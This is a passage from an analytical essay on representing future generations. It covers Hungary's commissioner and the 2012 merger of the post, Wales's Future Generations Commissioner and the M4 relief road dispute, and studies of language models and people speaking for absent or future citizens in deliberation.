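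Protect the Future, a Hungarian environmental group, spent years campaigning for the post. In 2001 the constitutional lawyer László Sólyom helped it draft a bill, which parliament did not pass. By 2007 Sólyom was president, and the group was trying to win over all five parties in parliament.

*The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact* (Tóth Ambrusné, 2010) describes how the campaign to create the commissioner succeeded. The Free Democrats wanted the state to cost less, and agreed once the plan also abolished the post of deputy civil rights commissioner. Fidesz, then the main opposition party, liked the idea of an official with strong powers to investigate state authorities. The campaigners held a press conference right after the parties' talks so that nobody could quietly back out. Parliament passed the law almost unanimously at the end of 2007.

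Choosing the commissioner proved harder. President Sólyom nominated candidates, and two thirds of parliament had to accept them. Three votes failed, and the parties complained that Sólyom had not consulted them. In May 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, to a six-year term.

Fülöp had no voters to please. His term was two years longer than parliament's, and he could be removed only by a two-thirds majority and for exceptional reasons. Like Mansbridge's selection model, the arrangement relied on picking the right person at the start. Candidates had to be outstanding scholars or have ten years' practice in environmental law (Krajnyák 2023, *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights*).

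### What the commissioner could do

Fülöp could investigate after a complaint from anyone or on his own initiative. He and his staff could enter any premises and read any document without a court's permission. A public body he criticised had to reply by a deadline but did not have to follow his recommendations.

The commissioner's stronger powers depended on the courts. He could seek the suspension of an official decision that looked illegal and threatened irreversible damage, and start a lawsuit or join someone else's. Ministries had to consult him on bills that affected the environment. He could speak in parliament and ask the Constitutional Court to review a law.

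Parliament gave the office 266.8 million forints in 2009, or about 1.3 million US dollars, and 259.2 million in 2010. Its staff included nineteen lawyers but only two economists, two biologists and one engineer. Fülöp's office received 422 complaints by the end of 2009, according to its *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010). Staff opened 271 investigations, completed 97 and found improprieties in 26 cases. Fülöp reported that the authorities he addressed accepted his arguments and changed their decisions about half the time.

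Ministers evaded these powers. One minister repeatedly refused to hand over documents about how the government was using its income from selling emission rights. Some bills reached the commissioner too late for him to comment properly. The government also kept him out of its preparations for European Union negotiations, although the law gave him a part in them.

Parliament could also override the commissioner's objections. He opposed a bill that let the authorities excuse users of thermal water from pumping it back underground. The parliamentary environment committee supported him unanimously and President Sólyom vetoed the bill, but parliament passed it anyway.

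### A radar station and a power plant

The office's clearest success concerned Tubes, a hill near the city of Pécs where the military wanted to build a radar station. The site lay in the protective zone around the drinking water source for 160,000 people. Fülöp's investigation found that the plan broke the zone's requirements in many respects. The Budapest Metropolitan Court nevertheless allowed the project, holding that a special law easing the rules for military construction overrode the rules protecting water.

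Fülöp asked the Supreme Court for an extraordinary review, and the court annulled the construction licence. The military could have applied again, but the defence minister announced that the station would not be built on Tubes.

Residents had protested for years, so Fülöp cannot take all the credit, but he brought the challenge that succeeded. It was also easy to speak for future people in this case, because they will certainly need clean water. They may also benefit from air defence, but Fülöp's job was to protect the environment, and he left the case for air defence to the military.

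A developer planned to build a straw-burning power plant in Szerencs, a town in the Tokaj wine region, within the buffer zone of a world heritage site. Fülöp's staff found that growing energy crops would endanger the traditional vineyards and that nobody had assessed the plant's effect on the heritage site. The supervisory authority rejected his recommendations, and a court sided with the authority. But the culture ministry accepted his related proposal for a law on world heritage sites and involved his office in drafting it.

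Future people have interests on both sides of the dispute in Szerencs. They may value an old wine landscape, but they will also have to live with the climate that today's power plants help create. Fülöp's own report criticised Hungary for relying too heavily on non-renewable energy, and a straw-fired plant runs on renewable fuel. His staff had good procedural grounds for objecting, since the authorities had skipped important assessments, but those grounds do not show whether people in 2100 would prefer the vineyards or the power plant.

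### Deciding what future people need

Fülöp later described his approach to representing the unborn as "more pragmatic than philosophical". In an interview with Lotherington, a fellow trustee of a foundation for democracy and sustainable development, he said that local communities know their environmental problems best. He counted the young and the unborn as part of the community and expected open local discussion to filter out selfish and short-sighted economic interests.

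The office received plenty of evidence through complaints, but all of it came from people already alive. Many complained about building plans, noise or smells. In the village of Heréd, a man objected to the noise from a playground opposite his house, and the commissioner found that the council had mishandled his complaint. The man deserved a proper answer, but he wanted a quieter street, and the children using the playground were the closest to a future generation in the dispute.

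A trustee who waits for complaints will also hear too little about slow or distant harms. The commissioner's report noted that the public paid less attention to protecting waters and nature. Fülöp could open investigations himself, which helped, but his staff had a large backlog of complaints.

The office's second guide was constitutional law. Hungary's constitution at the time gave everyone a right to a healthy environment but did not mention future generations. The Constitutional Court had filled part of the gap in 1994, in a case about the privatisation of protected natural land. It held that the state may not reduce existing legal protection of the environment unless it must do so to protect another fundamental right or constitutional value.

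Fülöp adopted this as his general standard. When a Budapest council planned denser building on a former railway estate near a motorway, he objected that the plan would add to pollution in an already heavily polluted area. The council agreed to assess the environmental effects and review the plan.

Anyone acting for unborn people can apply the rule without guessing their tastes, which is an important advantage. The rule resembles the less demanding version of Thompson's principle, applied to the environment instead of self-government. Its weakness is that it treats existing law as good enough. If the law already allows serious damage, as it did with greenhouse gases, keeping protection at the same level lets the damage continue.

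The office therefore relied on its own experts on climate change. They calculated how much greenhouse gas Hungary could emit between 2000 and 2049, and planned scenarios for cutting emissions by 80 percent by 2050. Fülöp asked the political parties to put this target in their election programmes. He also criticised the 2010 budget for neglecting green investment, but Tóth Ambrusné concedes that his statement, a letter to the prime minister and a conference had no effect on the budget.

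Claims of success in this area need some caution because they come from the office's own staff. Tóth Ambrusné, who was a legal adviser there, counts state funding for gene banks that preserve crop varieties as one of the office's successes. But in the report for the same period, the commissioner complained that this funding was shrinking each year and that the shortage had seriously damaged the gene bank network.

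The law also left it unclear whom the commissioner was acting for. *Models for Protecting the Environment for Future Generations* (Science and Environmental Health Network and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, 2008) distinguishes ombudsmen, who review laws and give advice, from guardians, who argue for the best interests of people unable to represent themselves. Fülöp did some of both. But his legal duty was to protect everyone's right to a healthy environment, including that of people now living, and he thought the interests of living and future people largely overlapped. They often do, as they did in Pécs, but this view gave him little guidance for cases where protecting future people would require living people to give up something they wanted to keep, such as cheap fuel or a shorter drive to work.

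### The merger of 2012

In 2010 Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to replace the constitution without any other party's help. Its new constitution, the Fundamental Law, took effect at the start of 2012. It replaced Hungary's four ombudsmen, for civil rights, minorities, data protection and future generations, with a single commissioner for fundamental rights.

Fülöp told Lotherington that there had been an attempt to abolish his office. Hundreds of civic groups, along with religious organisations and some political forces, defended it. Future generations kept a deputy commissioner within the new office, though their representative lost much of his power. The Fundamental Law also gave their interests a firmer place in the constitution by stating for the first time that Hungary must preserve its natural resources for them.

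| | Commissioner, 2008–2011 | Deputy commissioner, since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Parliament, on the president's nomination | Parliament, on the general commissioner's proposal |
| Investigations | Opened his own | Proposes them to the general commissioner |
| Replies | Public bodies had to answer his statements | Nobody has to answer the deputy's policy statements |
| Lawsuits and constitutional review | Acted in his own name | Asks the general commissioner to act |
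| Resources | 35 staff and a separate budget | Works within the general commissioner's office |

The last two rows matter most when the deputy and the general commissioner disagree. The deputy can still speak out, although the Office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights' *Policy statements* specifies that the deputy consults the general commissioner first. A deputy who thought a new radar station endangered a city's water could not take the case to court alone.

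The main arguments for the merger are that a single office needs only one administration and can interpret rights consistently, whether a complaint concerns water or a minority school. The Free Democrats had already worried in 2007 about the cost of another institution. Developers and public bodies often disputed Fülöp's right to investigate them, for instance when he looked into the reorganisation of regional water companies. A general ombudsman with a wider remit would face fewer such challenges.

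These are reasonable arguments for sharing a building, a budget and a complaints desk, but not for taking away the specialist's right to open an investigation or go to court. Parliament could have let the deputy keep those powers and still saved money.

The data protection commissioner lost his post at the same time. Jóri (2026), in *Az adatvédelmi biztos végnapjai* ("The last days of the data protection commissioner"), recalls that his institution and his career as an ombudsman both ended on the last day of 2011. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by cutting his term short. The ruling rested on the requirement that member states have independent data protection authorities, and no similar rule protected the commissioner for future generations.

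Revenge for Fülöp's criticism does not explain the merger very well, because the budget and ministers he attacked in his first report belonged to the Socialist-led governments before 2010. Fidesz had supported the post while in opposition, when strong powers to investigate the state threatened other parties' governments. Once in government itself, Fidesz could have found the post less attractive without holding a grievance against Fülöp.

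The protections around Fülöp's term made it difficult for parliament to dismiss him, but a party with two thirds of the seats could abolish his post. He had no constituents who could punish that party at an election. Living people who cared about his work defended him, and they saved a smaller version of the post.

Israel had already closed a similar office. In 2001 its parliament, the Knesset, created a commission for future generations that could demand information from state agencies and give an opinion on bills. The commissioner could also ask a parliamentary committee for reasonable time to prepare that opinion, and he claimed this right even when the Knesset faced a legal deadline. According to Krajnyák, this gave the commissioner an informal veto, which he used to bargain. His term ended in 2006, and the Knesset abolished the commission the following year, partly because of its cost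 and partly because members feared it had too much power over their work. Fülöp could not delay legislation in this way, so weaker powers might not have saved the Israeli office either.

### The deputies and the position in 2026

Fülöp left in August 2012, 21 months before his original term would have ended. His successor, Marcel Szabó, took over as deputy that October. According to the general commissioner's office in *Dr. Marcel Szabó*, he had just spent a year as a ministerial commissioner in the Ministry of Public Administration and Justice, working on natural resources that cross Hungary's borders. He brought relevant knowledge but came directly from the government he would now have to watch. As deputy, he started an international network of institutions for future generations in 2014.

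Szabó left in November 2016 to become a judge of the Constitutional Court. Ákos Kozma, a later general commissioner, did the same in 2025. Parliament elects the court's judges, so an ombudsman who hopes to join them has a reason to avoid offending the majority. There is no evidence that this influenced either man. Still, officials with a long term and protection against dismissal are not fully independent if the people they criticise can offer them a better job.

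The third holder of the post, Gyula Bándi, is an environmental lawyer. Parliament re-elected him on 7 December 2022 with 163 votes, on Kozma's proposal, according to the office's notice *Dr. Gyula Bándi re-elected as Deputy-Commissioner for Future Generations*. The office says in *The Role of the Ombudsman* that its main approach has not changed since Fülöp introduced it. Fülöp saw continuity in the deputy's work, but he also told Lotherington that environmental protection in Hungary had declined and that civic groups faced an unfavourable political climate. That is a serious problem for an approach that depends on local people bringing complaints.

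The deputy's influence also depends on who the general commissioner is. At his parliamentary hearing, Kozma named climate protection as a priority but declined to comment on political decisions about it, as Daily News Hungary's *Hungarian ombudsman nominee vows to focus on children's rights, climate protection* reported. Governments make most of the decisions that determine a country's emissions, so a commissioner who won't comment on them can do little about the climate.

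Fidesz lost the 2026 election, and a new government took office that May. Imre Juhász, Kozma's successor, was still general commissioner in July, when Ancsy (2026), in *Az alapvető jogok biztosa az ukrán emberi jogi parlamenti biztossal találkozott*, reported on his meeting with his Ukrainian counterpart. Bándi's second term is due to end in late 2028, and there seems to be no report that the government has replaced him or changed his post.

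Larger changes may follow, because the new governing party also has two thirds of the seats. In June it proposed a constitutional amendment that would remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court, both of whom took office under Fidesz. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) criticised the plan for lacking due process safeguards. The government gave the public five days to respond and announced that work on a new constitution would follow later in the year, according to Central Asia Times (2026).

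A new constitution could bring back the separate commissioner, but the next party to win two thirds of the seats could abolish the post again. Parliament could prevent this by making the office harder to abolish than the rest of the constitution is to amend. Later generations would then have a more secure representative, but less freedom to replace it with something they preferred.

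## Wales's commissioner for future generations

Wales has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, under the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015, whereas Hungary's separate commissioner lasted less than four years. Derek Walker succeeded the first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, in 2023. The commissioner can advise public bodies and review their work, but cannot make them follow the advice.

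In Future Generations Wales' *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, the commissioner's office describes the role as protecting the interests of people not yet born. It says Wales is the only country with such a statutory post, although Hungary still has a deputy commissioner with a similar job.

### What the Act requires

The Act covers 56 public bodies, including councils, health boards and fire services, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026) by the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. The committee spent most of 2025 examining how well the Act works.

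Each public body must contribute as much as it can to seven goals: a prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible Wales, cohesive communities, and a vibrant culture with a thriving Welsh language. Public bodies must also meet present needs without compromising those of future generations. The Act sets out five ways for them to do this: thinking long term, preventing problems, involving the people concerned, collaborating with others, and considering how their objectives affect one another.

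These duties govern how a public body decides more than what it decides. A council planning a sports centre would have to think about its upkeep in thirty years and talk to residents and the health board, but could then choose whether to build it. Caer Smyth, a Cardiff University academic, told the Senedd committee that courts could probably review whether a body had taken the five ways of working into account, but that such procedural duties sometimes give judges limited scope. Campaigners have not yet used the Act to overturn a public body's decision, and attempts to use it against planning decisions on fast food outlets have failed.

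The commissioner's strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to formally review how a public body is working. The body must take part, provide evidence and respond to the recommendations, but it may reject them. Walker told the committee that this was not a strong power.

His deputy, Marie Brousseau-Navarro, distinguished three types of Welsh commissioner. Regulators, such as the Welsh Language Commissioner, enforce legal standards. Champions, such as the Children's Commissioner, defend the rights of a particular group. Promoters, such as the Future Generations Commissioner, encourage and advise. Walker called promoters the weakest of the three. The least powerful commissioner therefore serves the group least able to defend itself, since even children can complain to their champion.

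### The M4 relief road

The M4 motorway crosses south Wales and passes through the Brynglas Tunnels at Newport. Peters reports in *Plaid rules out Newport M4 relief road as minister promises 'balanced package'* that the tunnels opened in 1967 to carry 30,000 vehicles a day and now regularly carry more than 75,000. Senedd Research's *Black route blocked* (2019) traces proposals for a relief road back to the early 1990s. By 2016 the Labour government favoured the "black route", a 14-mile motorway south of the city across the wetlands of the Gwent Levels.

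A public inquiry into the plan lasted a year and ended in spring 2018. Howe suggested that the road was at odds with the Act. The government called this "wholly unwarranted" in its closing submission (Clark, 2018, *Future Generations chief under fire for M4 relief road criticism*). Howe rejected the criticism.

Both sides could find support in the seven goals. More reliable journeys might make Wales more prosperous, but a motorway across a wetland would make it less resilient, and extra traffic would make it less globally responsible. The Act requires public bodies to pursue every goal but sets no priorities for when they conflict, so Howe and the ministers had to rely on their own judgment.

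On 4 June 2019 the First Minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected the scheme, although the inquiry's inspector had backed it. CILT(UK)'s *Newport motorway plans scrapped* (2019) gives his reasons as the £1.6 billion cost and the effect on the environment.

It is hard to tell how much Howe's objections mattered, since the cost alone might have stopped the road. Howe was among those who told the Senedd committee that it is difficult to show the Act caused any particular decision. Fülöp's part in stopping the radar station near Pécs is easier to trace because he brought the court case that annulled its licence.

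Drakeford's decision did not bind later governments, and the traffic problem remained. Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, took office after the election of May 2026. Its leader, Rhun ap Iorwerth, said that month that he still opposed the black route but wanted a "road-based solution", which might mean upgrading an existing dual carriageway through the south of Newport (Nation.Cymru's *Renewed calls for M4 relief road as FM pledges ‘roads based’ solution*).

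On the morning of 6 October 2026, with an announcement due that day, Walker urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards". He cited the summer's extreme heat and wildfires and reminded them that proposals for a relief road had already been rejected (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*).

That afternoon the deputy transport minister, Mark Hooper, announced an 18-month study of road improvements around Newport. Nation.Cymru's *Third Menai crossing plans revived as ministers announce study into M4 road* (2026) reports that he also restarted design work on a third bridge to the island of Anglesey. The transport blogger Chris Ames, drawing on the BBC and the government's press release, writes in *In search of the least best solution* (2026) that the study could consider expanding the tunnels or building a new motorway. Ministers have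 ruled out the black route, but the BBC understood that the study could still include a different motorway south of Newport. Over the next five years the government also plans road maintenance, changes to junctions, better use of alternative freight routes, and investment in stations and buses.

Ministers have therefore not approved a relief road, and the study should last until about April 2028. But they have already limited it to roads, so it cannot consider ways of reducing traffic. An earlier review by the engineering firm Arup left out tolls and road charges because the government was not pursuing them, reasoning that Ames calls circular. *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales says Welsh Government transport plans must pass* (2026), a statement Walker's office issued in response to the announcement, says the plans must pass a "future generations test". Walker has no power to stop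 a plan that he thinks fails it.

Most of the political pressure has come from people who want more road space. Ken Skates, Labour's Welsh leader, called for a relief road seven years after his own party dropped it (Ames, 2026, *Newport M4 congestion*). Labour then put down a motion on 21 October describing the government's plans as "inadequate" (Groves, 2026, *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans*). In November, Newport councillors demanded a relief road and warned that closing motorway junctions would be "reckless" (Thomas, 2026, *Councillors demand relief road instead of junction closure ‘carnage’*).

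These politicians answer to voters who sit in the traffic. People alive in 2080 cannot argue their case now, but they might not side with Walker. If most vehicles are electric by then, the climate argument against a motorway will be weaker. The argument about the Gwent Levels will probably last longer, because a damaged wetland is hard to restore.

### Energy policy and data centres

By March 2026 commissioners had used the section 20 power only twice, both times during Howe's term. That July, Walker announced a review of his own, called Project Ynni after the Welsh word for energy. According to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026), the review will examine how ministers and public bodies plan and deliver energy projects, and how Wales can move urgently to renewable energy while giving communities more of the benefit.

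Project Ynni assumes an urgent move to renewables, which is a reasonable judgment about what future people need. But the communities that would receive more of the benefit are made up of people alive now, and their interests can conflict with those of later generations, for instance if long negotiations over local payments delay a wind farm. The review will be more useful if it recommends what to do in such cases.

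Paying for reviews is also a problem. Howe told the Senedd committee that they are expensive, though the threat of one had sometimes been enough to make a public body act. The office used to save money for the years when it planned a review, but changes to accounting rules have stopped this. Walker launched Project Ynni four months after the committee called the situation unacceptable.

In November 2026, Walker went further and called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales (Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*). AI data centres use a great deal of electricity. In 2024 Wales had 154 megawatts of data centre capacity, the most in Great Britain outside London, which had 1,048. Developers plan to build several more data centres, and Wales has two AI Growth Zones (Senedd Research's *Data centres in Wales*, 2026). Walker cannot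 impose a pause himself, so he has to persuade the governments and planning authorities that can.

A government can lift a pause, whereas a finished data centre will probably use power and land for decades. The reasoning about option value supports a pause if it lets people learn something that could change the decision, such as whether the electricity grid can supply both data centres and homes. But a company that is turned away may build elsewhere and never come back, and if it builds where electricity is dirtier, it will do more harm to the climate. A pause on every project also treats a small centre with its own solar panels like a large one that needs a new gas plant. A fixed end date and a list of questions to answer would make the proposal easier to defend.

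### The Senedd committee's findings

The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee concluded in March 2026 that the Act was radical and still needed, but that public bodies had been too slow to implement it. Walker told the committee that Wales was not on track to achieve the seven goals, although public bodies were getting better at applying the Act. He had already warned in the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner* that the country was off target on health, climate and nature. Wales Environment Link, a network of environmental groups, cited an estimate that half of Welsh Government spending harmed the climate and nature.

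The committee also heard from nearly 350 members of the public. Few knew much about the Act, and many felt that public bodies ignored their views. One said the council listened to people on minor things, "like picking benches for a park", but never on anything important. Walker cited his own survey, in which nearly 80 percent of respondents had at least a fairly good understanding of the Act, but they were stakeholders, who are much more likely than other people to have heard of it.

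Witnesses disagreed most about enforcement. The Welsh Local Government Association pointed out that the Act sets no consequences for decisions that fail to advance the goals. Health and environmental officials feared that penalties would replace a cooperative relationship with one based on compliance. Two academics warned against making the commissioner too powerful, citing the fate of the Israeli post. Jane Hutt, then the minister responsible, said that the government had chosen not to give people legally enforceable rights under the Act.

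The committee found opinion fairly evenly split and proposed a compromise in which the commissioner still could not give orders, but could ask a court to rule on a decision that seemed contrary to the Act's principles and goals. Fülöp had a similar right in Hungary.

How much this would achieve depends on what judges could decide. If they could examine only the procedure, a commissioner might force ministers to consider road charges before approving a motorway, but ministers could still approve it. If judges could also decide whether the motorway conflicted with the goals, they would have to weigh prosperity against wetlands. That is a political choice, and judges are no better placed than ministers to know how future people would make it.

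The commissioner's funding is small for the size of the task. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the office receives £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or about £5 for every £100,000. The cancelled relief road would have cost a thousand times the office's annual funding. The government also sets the commissioner's funding, which the committee saw as a possible threat to his independence and candour.

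The committee made eight recommendations. The table compares the main ones with the positions of the Labour government that left office in May 2026.

| Issue | Committee's recommendation | Labour government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the Act | Draft findings by June 2027, changes in place before the 2030 election | Left the decision until after the 2026 election |
| Public awareness | Hold a national conversation by the end of 2029 | Wanted to repeat the 2014 conversation |
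| Spending on prevention | Reconsider the Auditor General's advice to encourage more of it | Rejected the advice, to leave public bodies free to manage their budgets |
| Enforcement | Consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges | Saw no need for further change |
| Commissioner's independence | Let the office keep reserves, then consider having the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner | Open to adjusting how reviews are funded |

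Neither that government nor its successor seems to have published a reply to the report itself. The committee addressed most of its recommendations to the next government, which does not have to adopt them.

### Where the office gets its judgments

Future generations cannot express their wishes, so the office relies on the seven goals in the Act, what living people say, and the commissioner's own judgment.

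Living people also shaped the goals, so they are one generation's view of what later generations will need. A national conversation in 2014, called "The Wales We Want", informed the drafting of the Act, which the National Assembly, now the Senedd, then passed.

Part of that view is safe, since it is hard to imagine people in 2100 who would rather be ill. The goal of a thriving Welsh language is different, because whether future people value Welsh will depend partly on whether anyone teaches it to them. Legislators therefore could not rely on those people's wishes and had to decide for them. There is still a good argument for the goal, since future people could abandon a living language much more easily than they could revive a dead one.

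Consulting living people gives the office better evidence about some subjects than others. Residents know which bus they need, but they have no special knowledge of what their great-grandchildren will want, and they may prefer a quicker drive to work now. *A Warning from the Future* (Walker, 2026) makes better use of living people's experience when it blames today's poor health and high energy bills partly on past failures to plan ahead. People alive now were the future generation when decisions were made forty years ago. Their complaints about those decisions are evidence of what people come to regret, though their successors may regret different things.

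### An invented child from 2050

Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword by Ameerah, a character the office invented, who is ten years old and lives in Wales in 2050. She thanks the people of the 2020s for being bold and says that the air is clean, people have enough to live good lives, and "Cymru [Wales] is top of the world". Below her message, Walker explains that it comes first because people can truly understand the future only when they imagine looking back from it. He adds that he made each of his recommendations with her in mind.

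An invented child can make officials care, and so may reduce what Setälä calls negligence. An official who skims a table of emissions may pay more attention to a girl with a name and an age.

But Ameerah does nothing to prevent misrepresentation of future people's interests, and may make it harder to notice. She tells her readers "You said Cymru Can", using the name of Walker's own strategy. The office has written praise for its own programme in the voice of someone the programme is meant to benefit, and no real child of 2050 can object.

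The foreword also assumes that the policies worked and that everyone welcomed the results. Ameerah admits that the choices were not always easy, but she mentions no one who lost out, such as a cousin who moved away because a data centre went to another country or a friend who wishes Newport had its motorway. She has no complaint of her own either. Because of the non-identity problem, no actual ten-year-old in 2050 could say that she would have been worse off if Wales had chosen otherwise.

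Several invented children who disagreed would be more useful than one. One might live beside the congested tunnels, another might live on the Gwent Levels, and a third might resent paying off the debt for a railway. Their opinions would still be guesses, but readers could see which guesses the policy depended on. Researchers have begun to test whether imagined future people change what a group decides.

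The office could also ask real children. It counts more than 220,000 babies born in Wales since the post began in 2016. The oldest are now ten, the same age as Ameerah, and were born after the Assembly passed the Act. They can judge some of the decisions adults made on their behalf by saying what they think of their schools, streets and rivers. Unlike Ameerah, they can disagree with the commissioner, though their views would come too late to change those decisions and would cover only the first few years of their effects.

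### The commissioner in Rehfeld's table

Rehfeld's first distinction is between aiming at the good of all and aiming at the good of a part. In practice, Walker aims at the good of all of Wales over time. The Act protects present needs as well as future ones, and his recommendations include fair pay and better access to culture for people alive today. The distinction still does not fit the office neatly, because the annual report calls him a guardian of future generations, which suggests that he serves a part.

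When the commissioner checks whether a council has set objectives that contribute to the seven goals, he applies a standard that legislators wrote. But the Act doesn't mention motorways or data centres, so he relies largely on his own judgment when he opposes a motorway or calls for a pause on data centres.

Ministers have ways to punish criticism, since the First Minister appoints the commissioner and the government sets the budget. Yet Howe opposed the government's largest road scheme, and Walker publicly warned ministers on the day of their announcement. On the most contested questions, the office has therefore shown little responsiveness to sanctions and belongs in the same row as Burke's ideal member of Parliament. A commissioner who softened a report to protect next year's budget would belong in a lower row, though the public might never find out.

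Unlike Burke, who had a vote in Parliament, Walker can only argue, and ministers and public bodies make the final decision. This limits the harm a mistaken commissioner could do, which matters because nobody can check his judgment with the people he speaks for. It also means that ministers can accept his account of what future generations need and still decide to build the road.

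## Language models speaking for absent people in public deliberation

The ten-year-old in the Welsh commissioner's foreword spoke from a fixed script, but a language model can follow a live discussion and speak for people the participants have overlooked. Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this with a group of students in *The Empty Chair*. The title refers to a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for someone absent.

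### An assembly of 19 students

The students met for three days to recommend how their university should cut its carbon emissions. Organisers paid them, but they had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. No staff took part. At an earlier assembly, students had struggled to convincingly play characters written for them, so Fulay and Roy had OpenAI's GPT-4o play characters instead.

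In the hour-long test, the students worked in four groups. For the first half hour, each group drafted questions for a panel of experts while the tool transcribed the conversation. The model then read the transcript and invented three people with a stake in the outcome, each with a job, an income, political views and a life story. Its instructions required at least one of them to have little interest in sustainability. The students chose a character, and the model wrote in that person's voice what the group had got wrong or missed. It could also suggest a question for the panel.

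Many of the characters owned small local businesses or worked in the university's facilities department. One student said that a shopkeeper called Tony "can't afford to care" about climate change. Two groups sent the panel questions about costs to small businesses, and these questions closely resembled the model's own.

Students agreed most strongly that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives, and one praised it for providing "blind spots on demand". They rated the model's questions lower, because many were too general or repeated what the group already had, and most never reached the panel. The instructions to keep questions "relatively general" and not too specific to the character's background probably contributed to this, and a developer could easily change them.

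Overreliance is harder to fix. One student feared the tool would stifle diverse voices "by acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and wanted it to list missing points instead of inventing people. Fulay and Roy did not ask real shopkeepers whether Tony spoke for them, though there were presumably some near the campus. They also did not compare the tool with another exercise. After the first day, the students reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had also taken part in other discussions that day.

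In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues based their characters on opinions from a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. Sixteen master's students, in groups of four, discussed one climate policy with an AI that introduced characters to represent people missing from the group, and another with an AI that looked for common ground. Two of the four groups moved further in the direction they already leaned with the common-ground AI, while most groups became more moderate with the characters. The students reported learning more from the characters, but not feeling more respect or empathy for other opinions. Xia and colleagues call these results descriptive, which is fair with only four groups.

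### Human stand-ins for future people

People spoke for those absent from public deliberation before language models did. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo developed Future Design, a method in which some participants in a discussion speak as members of a future generation. *Future design* (Saijo, 2025) describes the method's purpose as activating people's ability to put the happiness of future generations first.

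Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested the idea in a game with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology. The students played in groups of three, with five groups forming a chain, like successive generations. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money to share. The first group could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both of the next group's options by 900 yen, while taking the smaller sum left them unchanged. If every group took the larger sum, the fifth would get nothing from the game.

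In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group had instructions to negotiate for later groups, although that person's pay still came from the present group's money. Of the 35 groups with such a stand-in, 21 (60 percent) took the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with 7 of the 25 groups without one (28 percent).

The stand-ins seem to have persuaded the other members of their groups, 54 percent of whom ended up favouring the smaller sum, compared with 28 percent of students in groups without a stand-in. The stand-ins made the most difference in groups where at least one member had not scored as "prosocial", or concerned with other people's outcomes, on a questionnaire. Of these groups, 13 of the 21 with a stand-in chose the sustainable sum, compared with none of the 9 without one.

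The sixty group decisions are weaker evidence than sixty independent ones, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have done what they thought the experimenters wanted.

The game also removed the hardest part of speaking for future people, which is knowing what they want. A payoff table showed every stand-in how much money each choice would leave the later groups. In Setälä's terms, the experiment tested a remedy for neglecting future people's interests, but not for misrepresenting them. Misrepresentation becomes a risk outside the laboratory. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes using the method in a Japanese municipality, where participants had no table showing what later residents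 would want.

Maruyama, in *The Transformation of Environmental Ethics through Generative AI*, plans to have a language model play the future generation in Future Design, but has not yet reported results. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), the closest large test, showed American parents two versions of 2050, one after weak climate action and one after strong action. Some parents read about both versions in a formal report, others in AI-written letters from a stranger in 2050, and the rest in letters that seemed to come from their own grown-up child.

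Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations. Neither had a detectable effect on support for climate policy or on whether parents gave a 50-cent bonus to a tree-planting charity. Letters from the parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger. The letters also made the good future seem less likely. The analysis covers the 1,654 parents who opened both versions of 2050. Of these, 659 had the report, 515 had one kind of letter and 480 had the other. The uneven group sizes suggest that more people gave up on the letters. Those who kept reading were probably more receptive than average, which makes the lack of effect on policy support and donations more striking.

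Unlike the letters, the stand-ins in Kochi could argue back and had a share in the decision. That may explain why only the stand-ins changed decisions, but a game about small sums of money differs from national climate policy in too many other ways to be sure.

### Simulated citizens compared with real ones

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, September 2026) tested a more ambitious use of language models, as substitutes for a whole public. The researchers checked simulated Koreans against two national surveys and a real citizens' panel.

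For the surveys, they gave a model 640 profiles of fictional Koreans and had it answer eight two-choice policy questions as each person. With their main model, GPT-6-sol, the simulated share choosing an answer differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On one housing question, 98 percent of the simulated citizens chose an answer that only 53 percent of real respondents preferred.

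The simulation was no more reliable at predicting differences between groups. When the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, it got the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. Simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region also gave answers that were far too similar. With the original questionnaire, two of them picked the same pair of options 46 to 47 percent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 percent for two real people. Adding a detailed life story to the demographic facts did not bring the answers closer to the survey results.

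The simulated citizens then debated in groups of six. They answered one another's points, and between 35 and 50 percent changed sides. But when Jang and colleagues reran the debates with each agent seeing only its own earlier statements, the groups reached nearly the same split in five of six models, so most of the apparent persuasion did not depend on other agents' arguments.

The real panel met in 2017 to advise the South Korean government on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built 498 agents using the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The table gives the percentage in favour of finishing the reactors among those who took a side.

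| Stage | Real panel | Range across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0 | 28.7 to 89.0 |
| After reading the arguments | 59.3 | 34.0 to 63.3 |
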